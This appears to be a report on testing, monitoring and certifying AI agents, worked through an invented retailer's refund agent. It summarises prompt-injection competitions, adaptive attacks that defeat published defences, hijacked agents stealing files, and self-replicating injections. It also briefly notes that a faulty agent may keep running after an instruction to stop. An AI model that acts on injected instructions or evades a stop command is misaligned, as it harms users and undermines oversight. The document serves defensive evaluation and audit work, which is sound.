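The instructions given to red-teamers can affect the results. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, in which the time allowed ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks. It also reports 22,500 automated attacks on five models, in which only the instructions to the attacking model varied. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples and less often when they defined the harm. These attacks tried to draw out harmful content, so the pattern may differ for agents that make payments. But a vendor could evidently improve its results by rewording the instructions, so a buyer should ask to read them.

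Severity needs its own entry in the results, as it does in a performance test. In CAISI's tests, five kinds of hijacking succeeded 57% of the time on average, but the attacks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom.

The retest repeats each successful message because an attack may work only some of the time. If a message succeeds on half its attempts, a single replay has a 50% chance of failing even if nothing was fixed, while the chance of twenty failures in a row is about one in a million. Replays only check known weaknesses, so the testers also need time to look for new ones.

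Testers can decide what to attempt by starting from the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026* by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. Zhao and colleagues use the same list as a reference point for several common claims about agents. Its ten risks are goal hijacking, tool misuse, abuse of identity and privileges, compromised suppliers, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of people's trust in agents, and rogue agents. The invented retailer can mark each risk as tested, inspected or not applicable, since readers can't tell what was checked from a bare claim to cover the OWASP Top 10. If its agent has no tool that runs code, for example, unexpected code execution may need only a check of the tool list.

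### Two public competitions

The most detailed recent evidence comes from *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a three-week competition with a $40,000 prize pool. In it, 464 people attacked 13 leading models of 2025. The researchers wrote 41 scenarios in areas such as online shopping, finance and software development. In each, an agent had an innocent task, and the participant controlled one piece of the material it read. The participant could see the conversation so far and knew which harmful action to aim for. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took that action and its final reply gave no sign of it.

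Participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants still broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had proposed the competition, but participants didn't know which model they were attacking.

These rates are too low for a retailer in one respect, because an unauthorised payment costs the same whether or not the agent mentions it afterwards. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, twice its headline rate. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 imply about 2%, four times its headline rate.

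In other respects the test was harsher than real use, because participants knew more than most attackers would and the organisers had asked vendors to switch off the filters that some run by default. The successes were not fully repeatable. When the researchers reran a selection, at least half of the successful attacks on Claude and GPT models worked again on the same model.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on an earlier, larger competition, in which almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models across 44 scenarios. They caused more than 62,000 policy violations, again a success rate of about 3%, but the low rate per attempt gave little protection against repeated attempts. On a selected set of attacks, one attempt produced between 20% and 60% of the prohibited behaviours, depending on the model, and ten attempts produced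 nearly all of them for most models.

Newer models resist attacks better. The Decoder reports that attackers' success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 on a test by Gray Swan, the security company that hosted the 464-person competition. In 129 browser scenarios, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded.

A system that resists every attack in one setting may not do so in another. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the success rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

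### No breach in 5,000 attempts

The hypothetical retailer's retest found no breach in 5,000 attempts. If these were a random sample of future attacks, the 3/n formula for n error-free tests would put the breach rate below 0.06%, at 95% confidence. But the formula doesn't apply to red-team attempts, because they are neither representative of future attacks nor independent of one another.

Real attackers watch how an agent responds and adapt. CAISI tested an agent built on a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the strongest attack already known succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers then developed attacks specifically for that model, and the best of them succeeded 81% of the time against the same agent. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) report that adaptive attacks beat most of 12 published defences more than 90% of the time, though most of the defences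 were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero.

Many attempts in adversarial tests are near-copies of one another. He et al. ran two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the same small model. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the practice tasks and RL-Hammer on 33.39%. The researchers then retrained one copy of the model on each tool's successful attacks and tested both copies against three kinds of attack they had not seen. In the worst case, attacks succeeded 47.5% of the time against the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection and 27.5% of the time against the copy trained on RL-Hammer's. The researchers attribute this to the tools repeatedly rewording a few techniques, so that the model learned to resist only those few, even from thousands of examples.

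Zorz (2026) notes in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that those percentages represent only 19 and 11 tasks out of 40, all of them known weak spots. The same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups, so it is suggestive but not conclusive.

People also write repetitive attacks. In the 464-person competition, one participant wrote 63 near-identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

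If the retailer's 5,000 attempts were rewordings of ten techniques, they would be closer to ten observations than to 5,000. Even if those ten were a random sample of all techniques, which they aren't, up to 26% of techniques might still work. The retailer couldn't use that share to predict the number of bad refunds, because attackers will reuse whichever technique succeeds.

A red-team report should count distinct techniques as well as attempts. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) argues for tracking the distribution of attacks alongside their success rate. *AutoPI* (2026) observes that most earlier automated injection tools aimed for success and efficiency but did not explicitly aim for diversity. Some newer projects measure diversity, for instance by counting distinct combinations of method, consequence and environment.

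The success rate of repeated attacks can't be calculated from the single-attempt rate alone. CAISI's attacks succeeded 57% of the time on a single try and 80% of the time within 25 tries. If every try had independently had a 57% chance of success, 25 tries would almost always have been enough, but some tasks were much harder to hijack than others.

A test can also end too soon, before attacks start succeeding more often. In the competition, attacks on several models began succeeding more often somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants had discovered an effective technique and reused it.

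The clean retest shows only that these testers found no way in with the access, brief and time they had. That is still useful to know, particularly if the same team broke a competing agent under the same conditions. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends such comparisons to people choosing a model.

### Filters and permissions

An input filter is meant to recognise hostile text before the agent acts on it. Nobody can list every hostile text, so testing provides the only evidence that a filter works, with the limits just described. The same is true of training a model to resist attacks and of adding warnings to its instructions.

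A permission limit restricts what the agent can do, whatever it has read, so an auditor can test it without imagining what an attacker might write. If the payment system refuses automatic refunds above €200, the auditor can read the setting, check that the agent has no other way to pay, and try a refund of €201.

This works only if the limit is in a system the agent can't change and the auditor inspects the version in use. Inspection also can't replace records of what the agent did.

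A permission can also be too broad. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without establishing which actions it is allowed to take there. If the €200 limit were the only control, a hijacked refund agent could repeatedly pay €200 to strangers. The invented retailer already restricts payments to the account that paid for the order. If the payment system also caps total refunds on an order at its price, an attacker can at most get back the price of a purchase and keep the goods. An auditor can check both rules by inspection, and the retailer can calculate its largest possible loss on any order.

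The retailer still needs a filter or some other check for fraud within those limits. But Dziemian and colleagues conclude from their results that better-trained models aren't enough, and they call for designs that restrict agents' capabilities and keep untrusted text from controlling their actions.

### The rule of two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a simple design rule, similar to the "rule of 2" that the Spanish data protection authority later adopted. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

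- It processes untrusted input.
- It can reach private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

A serious attack needs a way in, something worth reaching and a way to act on it, so removing any one of these prevents it. If the task needs all three, the agent should not act without a person or some other reliable check validating what it does.

The invented refund agent only came close to breaking the Spanish rule, because order histories may not count as sensitive data. Meta's rule covers any private data, so the agent breaks it whenever it pays a refund without approval. Each way of complying has a price:

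- Without untrusted input, customers would choose an order and a reason from a menu. They couldn't explain that the box was dry but the shoes inside were wet, and the retailer would hardly need a language model.
- Without private data or sensitive systems, the agent could explain the returns policy but couldn't look up an order, so it couldn't decide a refund.
- Without the power to act, the agent would propose refunds for staff to approve. At a minute each, 20,000 requests would take 333 hours a month, about two full-time jobs. Staff might also stop reading the proposals, and Meta itself warns about people who confirm blindly.

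Splitting the work into two sessions would probably cost less. In the first, a model with no access to orders or payments reads the customer's message and fills in a form. In the second, a model reads only the form and the order records, and decides the refund. Hostile text can't reach the session that pays as long as the form accepts only fixed reason codes and the signed-in customer's own order numbers. If a tenth of requests didn't fit the form, staff would have to handle 2,000 a month, which would take 33 hours at a minute each.

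Customers could still lie about why they were returning something. Meta also says the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes, or against less serious results of a prompt injection, such as misinformation in a reply. A chatbot can misstate a refund policy even if it has no access to private data or a payment tool.

### Fault injection

Systems also fail without an attacker. Fault injection, or chaos testing, means deliberately breaking something the agent depends on and recording what the agent does next. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers conduct or require such tests where applicable. A useful record shows whether the agent recovered, stopped safely or spread the error.

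| Fault (invented) | Agent recovers | Agent stops | Agent spreads the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The payment provider pays, but its confirmation times out | Looks up the payment before trying again | Passes the request to staff | Pays the customer twice |
| The order system gives a price of €4,500 for a €45 item | Finds the right price on the invoice | Reports the record as faulty | Refunds more than the customer paid |
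| The warehouse's agent reports every parcel as returned | Checks the warehouse's scanner log | Suspends refunds based on those reports | Refunds goods that never came back |

The test should run on a copy of the live system. For each run, the tester records the fault, when it began and how long it lasted, the final state of the accounts, and whether the agent alerted anyone. Timing matters because retrying is harmless if the connection failed before the payment, but may pay the customer twice if it failed afterwards. If the agent tells a customer "your refund is on its way" after a failed payment, the error has also reached the customer, even though no money has moved.

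The retailer can estimate the cost of timeouts but not of attacks, because attackers adapt to the agent and timeouts don't. Suppose the agent issues 15,000 refunds a month and 0.2% of confirmations time out, which is 30 a month. If the agent pays twice in a fifth of test runs with a timeout, the retailer can expect about six duplicate refunds a month. It could prevent them by giving each refund a unique reference, if the provider uses the reference to reject repeats. Real timeouts often come in clusters, so the retailer should also test what happens when every call fails for an hour.

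A corrupted partner agent is harder to test because the error may spread beyond the first agent that receives it. Cross (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* that OpenAI's automated red-teaming system found injections that spread like a computer worm. Agents copied the hostile text into their own emails and files. OpenAI saw this only in simulations, with no effects outside them.

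A test of the refund agent alone would miss that kind of spread. The retailer should corrupt the warehouse agent's reports in a copy of the whole system, then count how many agents act on the corrupted reports, how many refunds result and how many minutes pass before something stops the spread. If the payment system itself requires a matching entry in the scanner log, the test should produce no wrongly paid refunds.

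## Logs and monitoring in live use

Unlike tests on a copy of the system, where the tester chooses which faults to inject, live use brings unplanned faults and customer messages no tester imagined, and mistakes cost real money. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report that draws on three workshops and 87 papers, gives two main reasons to keep measuring a system after release: controlled tests leave out much of what happens in real use, and a model may answer the same request differently the next time.

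Live records can reveal drift, a change over time in the requests an agent receives or in how well it handles them. Suppose the invented refund agent wrongly decides 0.3% of ordinary requests and 5% of requests about gifts. In November, gifts make up 2% of requests, so the overall error rate is about 0.4%. After Christmas they make up 15%, and the error rate rises to about 1.0% although nobody has changed the agent.

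Live records also show whether and how people use an agent. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026) points out that intended users may abandon an agent even if it passes every benchmark. *TVS Sidekick* (2025) reports that the company TVS SCS UK logged more than 500 prompts to its AI assistant in two months and more than 250 in the next two. Counts like these can't show whether staff found the assistant unhelpful, ran out of uses for it or moved to another tool. Company logs also miss anything staff do with AI on their personal accounts, a problem Rao and colleagues heard about in their workshops.

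### What to log

The retailer needs to log every decision, including refusals and attempts that a control blocked. In their work on reliability engineering, Pan, Hong and Xie say a log should link each task to the system's configuration, the information it retrieved, its tool calls, the permission checks, any human intervention and the eventual effects. The log for one refund could look like this.

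| Field | Entry (invented) | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | R-48213, created before the payment and sent to the payment system with it | Matches the decision to the payment |
| Time | 14 November 2026, 10:42:07 | Puts events in order |
| Versions | Agent release 7, exact model version, prompt 31, refund policy 4 | Shows which test results apply |
| Request | Order 77120, "shoes arrived wet", link to the full message | Lets a reviewer decide the case again |
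| Information read | Order record and courier's note as they stood at the time | Separates a bad decision from bad data |
| Tool call | Refund €89.90 to the card that paid for the order | Gives the exact arguments |
| Authority | Automatic limit of €200 under policy 4 | Shows which rule or person allowed the payment |
| Outcome | Paid at 10:42:09; reopened on 20 November after a complaint | Records what happened, including later corrections |

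The authority field gets harder to fill in when agents delegate to one another. Tallam (2026) notes in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* that existing authorisation systems typically keep only the most recent caller. If the retailer's complaints agent asks the refund agent to pay, the log entry should name both agents and the customer or member of staff who started the chain.

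If the log and the payment provider's independent record share an identifier, a short program can compare them. A payment without a log entry suggests that the agent can make payments without logging them. If the log shows a payment that the provider never made, a customer may be waiting for money. Refusals produce no payment, so the retailer should also compare the number of logged decisions with the number of requests in its customer service inbox.

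### How long to keep it

Under the GDPR, companies may keep personal data no longer than its purpose requires, but the regulation sets no fixed period for a refund log. The AI Act's six-month minimum for logs applies only to high-risk systems, so the retailer has to choose its own period and justify it.

Some logs are too short-lived to serve as evidence. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) describes Agentverse, a platform that hosts agents, as offering only a rolling window of recent entries, with no searchable history and no alerts for unexpected behaviour. Such a log is useful for fixing recent bugs, but an auditor can't use it to check a claim about what an agent did two months earlier.

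Keeping everything creates its own risk, because an intruder could read any message that is stored. Removing names protects users less than people expect. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that timestamps and details of an agent's activity can be enough to identify its user.

The retailer could split the log, keeping full messages and photos for six months and the identifier, versions, amount, authority and outcome for three years. Three years would cover the two years after delivery in which EU buyers can generally claim against a seller for faulty goods. The three-year record is still personal data if the order number leads back to a customer, but it reveals much less. Staff should review their monthly sample before the messages are deleted and save each verdict with its reasons. The retailer should also suspend deletion for any case in dispute. Once a case's messages and photos are deleted,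 nobody can properly decide it again.

### Measures drawn from the log

Each of these measures needs a count of the cases it covers, and each can mislead on its own.

| Measure | Calculation | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled error rate | Wrong decisions ÷ randomly chosen decisions that staff reviewed | A small sample misses real changes |
| Blocked actions | Attempts that a control stopped, per 10,000 requests | A rise may mean more attacks, a worse agent or a stricter control |
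| Human overrides | Proposals that staff rejected or changed ÷ proposals they reviewed | A low rate may mean that staff aren't paying attention |
| Escalations | Requests the agent passed to staff ÷ all requests | A fall may mean that the agent guesses more often |
| Complaints | Complaints per 10,000 decisions | Customers seldom complain about overpayment |
| Near misses | Errors that caused no loss, grouped by what prevented it | The count rises when staff become more willing to report |
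| Time to stop | Time from the first alert to the agent's last payment | A test in office hours gives a flattering figure |

Only the sampled error rate estimates how often the agent is wrong, and only if the sample is random. Many companies choose cases differently. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2025) describes teams that have an AI judge score its confidence in each answer. Experts then read the low-confidence answers and a random selection of the rest.

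That is a sensible use of experts' time, but the retailer has to weight the results. Suppose the judge sends staff 2,000 of the month's 20,000 requests, and they find 80 errors. They also read 400 random requests from the other 18,000 and find one error, which implies about 45 in that group. The estimated total is 125 errors in 20,000 requests, or 0.6%. Dividing the 81 errors found by the 2,400 requests staff read would give 3.4%.

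Pan, Hong and Xie also suggest measuring the share of unsafe actions blocked by controls before taking effect. The retailer may know of 11 forbidden payments that its controls blocked and one that went through, which it discovered only through a sample or a complaint. Others may have gone through unnoticed, so 11 out of 12 probably overstates the share blocked.

### When reviewers reject almost nothing

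In the invented November, staff reviewed 412 proposed refunds above €200. Suppose they rejected four, an override rate of about 1%. The agent may be very good, or the staff may be approving whatever appears on the screen. If we ignore correct proposals that staff wrongly reject,

override rate = share of proposals that are wrong × share of wrong proposals that reviewers catch.

An override rate of 1% could mean that the agent is wrong 1% of the time and its reviewers are perfect, or equally that it is wrong 7% of the time and its reviewers catch one error in seven.

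People who review an AI agent's actions can miss most of the dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. To test how attentive such users are, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, once in each session, replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command that did no harm if approved. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

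Anthropic published these figures to promote an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also not protecting their own projects, and people guarding their employer's money may well do better. But the software developer Willison (2026), who wants more independent confirmation of the company's separate results on prompt injection, agrees that confirmation fatigue is real. Attention also seems to depend on what people have to approve, since the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents.

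The retailer can run a similar test by planting errors. Over a few months, it adds 40 wrong proposals to the approval queue, such as a refund for an order that never existed, and sets the payment system to refuse any that are approved. Staff should know that planted cases exist but not which ones they are, and the retailer should leave these cases out of its other statistics.

| Planted errors caught (invented) | Reviewers' catch rate, with 95% range | Share of real proposals that are wrong, if overrides are 1% |
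|---|---|---|
| 36 of 40 | 90% (77% to 96%) | About 1.1% |
| 6 of 40 | 15% (7% to 29%) | About 7%, possibly 3% to 14% |

In the second row, about 27 wrong proposals a month become about 23 wrong payments above €200. The planted cases have to resemble the agent's real mistakes, because a reviewer who spots a nonexistent order may still miss a refund that exceeds the purchase price by €20.

Overrides can also fall because people review less. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and that this share rises with experience. The retailer should therefore publish the override rate alongside the number of proposals reviewed.

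### How quickly a sample reveals a change

Suppose the agent normally gets 0.5% of decisions wrong, or 100 a month, and staff check a random 400 each month. They will find two errors on average, but the number will vary. The chance of finding k errors when the average is μ is approximately

e^(−μ) μ^k ÷ k!

If the retailer sets its alarm at five errors a month, it will get a false alarm in about 5% of months. If the true error rate doubles to 1%, the average rises to four errors, and the chance of finding five or more is only about 37%. There is about a one in four chance that the alarm will miss the doubling three months in a row, and by then the agent will have made 300 extra wrong decisions.

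Larger samples help a lot, and keeping a running score helps to a lesser extent. Each month the retailer adds the number of errors it found to the score, subtracts three, and resets the score to zero if it is negative. It raises an alarm when the score reaches three. Statisticians call this a cumulative sum, or CUSUM. Five errors one month and four the next would bring the score from zero to three, even though the second month looks unremarkable on its own.

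| Cases read each month | Alarm rule | Average time between false alarms | Average time to catch a doubling | Staff time at three minutes a case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | Five errors in a month | 19 months | 2.7 months | 20 hours |
| 400 | Running score of three | 38 months | 3.3 months | 20 hours |
| 1,000 | Ten errors in a month | 32 months | 1.8 months | 50 hours |
| 2,000 | 16 errors in a month | 21 months | 1.2 months | 100 hours |

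The running score halves the number of false alarms with no extra reading, but it takes about 18 days longer. It can't replace information that nobody collected. Reading 2,000 cases catches 84% of doublings in the first month.

Reading extra cases only when there is a reason to takes less staff time. For example, after an alarm at five errors, staff could read another 1,000 cases before anyone changes the agent. They would expect about five errors in those cases if the alarm was false and about ten if the error rate had doubled.

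These figures assume that the normal error rate is steady. If it changes from month to month for harmless reasons, such as sales and holidays, the monthly error counts will vary more. With twice the assumed variance and the same average of two, an alarm set at five errors would go off falsely in about 11% of months. The retailer should therefore set the threshold using several months of its own data.

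Naveed (2025), in *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, surveyed 91 practitioners, who reported that alert thresholds were hard to set and that monitoring added to their workload and caused alert fatigue. The retailer should therefore save immediate alerts for events serious enough that a single case warrants one, such as an attempt to pay a stranger.

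### Stopping the agent

An alert is useful only if someone can act on it. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (Levy and Berger, 2026) describes an agent that staff in the legal department of a large aerospace company had built and were using for sensitive work. When asked, nobody knew how the department would detect that the agent had stopped working correctly or who would receive the alert.

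A stop test measures how long it takes to stop the agent. The retailer raises a realistic alert without warning, preferably at night or on a weekend, and times each step from the alert to the agent's last payment, as shown in the payment record.

| Step | Time (invented) |
|---|---|
| The person on call sees the alert | 18 minutes |
| That person decides to stop the agent | 9 minutes |
| That person revokes the agent's access to the payment system | 3 minutes |
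| The last queued payment goes through | 15 minutes |
| Total | 45 minutes |

The test should cut off the agent's access from outside, because an agent that has gone wrong may keep running after an instruction to stop. Binance had to work out how to revoke access during the theft, a problem that a rehearsal would probably have revealed.

The retailer can use the stop time to calculate its maximum loss. If the payment system allows the agent at most 60 refunds an hour of up to €200 each, 45 minutes could cost €9,000. Without an hourly cap, an agent that issued a €200 refund every second would pay out €540,000 in that time. Lowering the cap may therefore be a cheaper improvement than hiring someone to watch the agent overnight.

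A full stop also makes honest customers wait. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which automatic blocking can interrupt legitimate work while a delay lets harm continue. Tallam lists six responses other than allowing or denying an action: pause it, escalate it to a person, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the action, defer it or roll it back. After an ambiguous alert, for instance, the retailer could lower the automatic limit from €200 to €50 while staff read more cases, and it should rehearse this response too.

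### When evidence expires

A finding about the agent's behaviour in November remains true of that month, but it is no longer a good guide to future behaviour once the model, prompt, tools or data change. Each test result should therefore be recorded with the versions it applies to.

Some of these changes happen without the deployer's knowledge. Levy and Berger say an agent can degrade while still producing plausible output when its model is updated, its search index goes out of date, a tool's interface changes or its permissions expire. They propose a "readiness contract", a set of minimum conditions that software checks on a schedule and after every known change. Their prototype reached the expected decision in all six scenarios they tried. They had written the scenarios themselves, so the trial does not show how many real failures the prototype would miss.

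A contract for the refund agent might require that the order system returns a price, that the payment system refuses a test refund of €201, that the agent gives the expected answers to 50 fixed requests, and that a named owner and deputy can be reached. Running the 50 requests every day would catch a badly broken model but not a rise in errors from 0.5% to 1%.

The retailer can keep a record of the changes it makes itself. Each entry gives the old and new versions, the reason for the change, who approved it, which tests were repeated and their results, the release date, and how to restore the old version. The retailer should decide in advance which changes require which tests.

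| Change | Tests to repeat (invented policy) |
|---|---|
| New model version | Full performance test, red-team retest and fault injection |
| New prompt | Full performance test and every attack that ever succeeded |
| New tool or wider permission | Inspection of limits, fault injection and new attacks aimed at the tool |
| New refund policy | Fresh answers from staff for affected cases, then a test on those cases |
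| New AI judge or reviewing staff | Planted errors |
| No known change for six months | Performance test on recent requests |

Small prompt edits belong in the table because a change that sounds like an improvement can make results worse, as the title of *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) indicates. New models can also make results worse. Some teams in *Measuring Agents in Production* found that upgrades broke their agents' workflows, and they had to keep running old models alongside new ones.

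Companies often release a new version to a small share of users first. If the retailer sends 5% of a week's requests, or about 230, to the new version, it would see about one error at an error rate of 0.5% and about two at 1%. The trial therefore can't detect a doubling of the error rate, though it would quickly expose a version that got a tenth of its decisions wrong.

Rolling back restores the old software but doesn't recover any money. It works only while the supplier still offers the old model, so the change record should include that model's retirement date. If the old model is no longer available, requests can go to staff instead.

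After an incident, the retailer should record the cause, repair the damage, fix the fault and check that the fix works. Because the fix changes the system, it triggers its own tests. Pan, Hong and Xie recommend comparing failure rates before and after a fix, along with a measure of how much the system was used.

How long it takes to confirm a fix depends on how often the fault used to occur. If the agent made six duplicate refunds a month, one month without any is strong evidence that the fix worked, because the chance of a clean month would be only about 0.2% if nothing had changed. If the fault occurred once every two months, the retailer needs about six clean months to reach 95% confidence.

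An improvement is harder to establish when failures cluster. Pan, Hong and Xie analysed two years of California reports on how often self-driving test cars left autonomous mode. Waymo's rate per mile seemed to be falling slightly, but the monthly counts varied about twice as much as a simple model assumes. Once the researchers allowed for this extra variation, they could no longer distinguish the trend from zero.

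### How companies monitor their agents

*Measuring Agents in Production* is the most detailed study of current practice. It draws on interviews with 20 teams and 306 survey responses, all collected between April and November 2025. Of the survey responses, 86 concerned agents in production or in a pilot. Every question was optional, and only 31 of those 86 respondents answered the one about evaluation methods.

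- 74% relied on people to check outputs.
- 52% used AI judges, and most of them combined the judges with human checks.
- 42% used fixed rules.

Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark set of their own. They relied on user feedback, production monitoring and A/B tests, which compare two versions on live users.

The 74% represents about 23 people, so even if the sample were random, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere from roughly 57% to 86%. The sample wasn't random, because the researchers recruited through their own networks and events, and they warn against treating the figures as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The question also covered checks during development, so the 74% is not the share of companies that monitor live decisions.

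Many of these agents also had closer supervision than the invented refund agent. Of 60 respondents, 68% said their agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and about half of the agents served the company's own employees. A retailer can't assume that practices that work under those conditions will be enough for an agent that pays customers on its own.

Other surveys suggest that companies record much more than they assess. In LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, 94% of respondents with agents in production had some way of observing them, and 71.5% could trace each step in full. Only 37.3% of organisations ran online evaluations, which score live output. Cleanlab's *AI Agents in Production 2025* (2025) found that fewer than one team in three was satisfied with its tools for observation and evaluation. Both companies sell such tools, so they gain from reporting a gap, but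 *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* also says that few organisations can reliably assess live quality beyond response times and basic error rates. Basic error rates count software failures, so they miss mistakes such as a refund to the wrong customer.

The retailer can find out how much its monitoring helps by recording, for each incident, whether the monitoring, a member of staff or a customer detected the problem first, and how much money had been lost by then.

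## Certificates and independent audit reports

Outsiders will rarely read the invented retailer's logs. An insurer or business partner is more likely to ask for a document in which someone vouches for the refund agent, and the retailer will want a similar document from the vendor that supplied the agent. The value of such a document depends on who wrote it and what they examined.

In a self-declaration, the vendor states that it meets a standard, and nobody else has checked. A certificate is a formal statement by another body that a product or management system meets a named standard. It is usually a page or two long and leaves out the test results. An attestation report is much longer. It contains an independent accountant's signed opinion on the vendor's statement about its controls, a description of the tests, and a list of the failures, which accountants call exceptions.

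SOC 2, an American reporting scheme for technology suppliers, produces attestation reports rather than certificates, although vendors often call themselves "SOC 2 certified". A vendor can truthfully say that it has a SOC 2 report even if the accountant's opinion is unfavourable, so a buyer has to read the report.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

The accountants' standard ISAE 3000 allows two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the accountant gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low and states a positive opinion, such as "the agent paid no refund above €200 without approval". For limited assurance, the accountant does less work, accepts a higher risk and concludes only that they found nothing to suggest the claim is false, which could be true even if they examined very little evidence.

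For the invented retailer, an accountant giving reasonable assurance might match every refund above €200 with its approval. For limited assurance, the accountant might interview the finance staff, read the policy and compare monthly totals. ISAE 3000 assigns no percentage to either level, so a reader needs the list of what the accountant did.

A SOC 2 report gives reasonable assurance through what American accountants call an examination. "Reasonable" describes how sure the accountant is about the controls, not how reliable the agent is.

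### Design and operation

Auditors judge a control's design separately from its operation, because either can fail alone. If a payment system blocks single payments above €200 but doesn't add up payments on the same order, the block can work as designed every day and still let through a larger refund split into smaller payments, because the design is flawed. If the system does add up the payments but a software update switches the check off for nine days, the design is sound but the control failed in operation.

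A SOC 2 Type 1 report covers the design of controls at a single date. A Type 2 report also covers how the controls operated over a period, typically several months, according to BriefGlance's *Voltaire's SOC 2 Audit Sets New Security Bar for AI in Insurance*. A vendor that has just launched an agent may have only a Type 1 report, which is acceptable for a few months but not for years.

Even a Type 2 report can miss a failure if the auditor tests only a sample of days. If the check was off for nine days out of 180 and the auditor picks 25 days at random, there is about a one in four chance that the sample includes none of the nine.

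### Five schemes

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and procedures a company uses to govern its AI. The Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes a two-stage audit. Stage 1 covers documents and design, and stage 2 covers how the management system works in practice. The certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit every year.

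Private certification bodies, not ISO, issue the certificates. A companion standard published in 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, sets the requirements for these bodies, including what their auditors need to know about AI. National accreditation bodies, such as ANAB in the United States and UKAS in Britain, check the certification bodies.

The standard requires a company to test its AI's reliability but sets no pass mark, as Trout and colleagues point out. In principle, a vendor could hold the certificate while its agent got one refund in ten wrong, provided it had planned, run and documented its tests and judged the result acceptable.

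SOC 2 comes from the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body. Umesh (2026), in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, describes it as a framework that licensed independent accountants use to assess an organisation's controls over its information systems. The criteria fall into five groups: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, of which only security is compulsory. Processing integrity concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately. It is the group most relevant to whether a refund is correct, but many vendors leave it out.

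The AICPA is revising the criteria for SOC 2 reports and will accept public comments until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). In November it also proposed new rules on how a company describes its system (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). The accounting firm KPMG expects the new criteria to cover emerging technologies such as AI. For now, a SOC 2 report on an AI vendor may contain nothing about how its agent behaves.

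STAR for AI belongs to the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that keeps a public registry of vendors' security controls. The requirements of STAR for AI come from a catalogue called the AI Controls Matrix and mostly concern cybersecurity. At the entry level, a vendor fills in a questionnaire about itself, so a buyer who finds a vendor in the registry should check whether anyone else examined the answers.

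AIUC-1 is the only one of the five written specifically for AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched it in 2025. It has more than 50 controls in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society.

The NIST AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance, and NIST offers no certification for it. A vendor that claims to be "NIST-certified" is therefore mistaken, and "aligned with NIST" is a self-declaration unless an outside firm has examined the vendor against stated criteria. However, Trout and colleagues expect American courts to look to the framework more than to ISO 42001 when deciding whether a company took reasonable care, because those courts prefer free public frameworks.

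| Scheme | Subject | Examiner | Frequency | Tests of the agent's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The company's management of AI | Certification body | Every three years, with yearly surveillance | The company must test, with no set pass mark |
| SOC 2 | Controls over a named service | Licensed accountant | Usually yearly; Type 2 covers a period | None required |
| STAR for AI | Mainly security controls | The company or an outside auditor, depending on the level | Depends on the level | The company must test, with no set pass mark |
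| AIUC-1 | A named agent and the controls around it | AIUC runs the tests; an auditor reviews the controls | Tests quarterly, audit yearly | Yes, with minimum scores |
| NIST framework | Whatever the company chooses | Nobody, unless the company hires someone | No cycle | Recommended, with no set pass mark |

### One risk under each scheme

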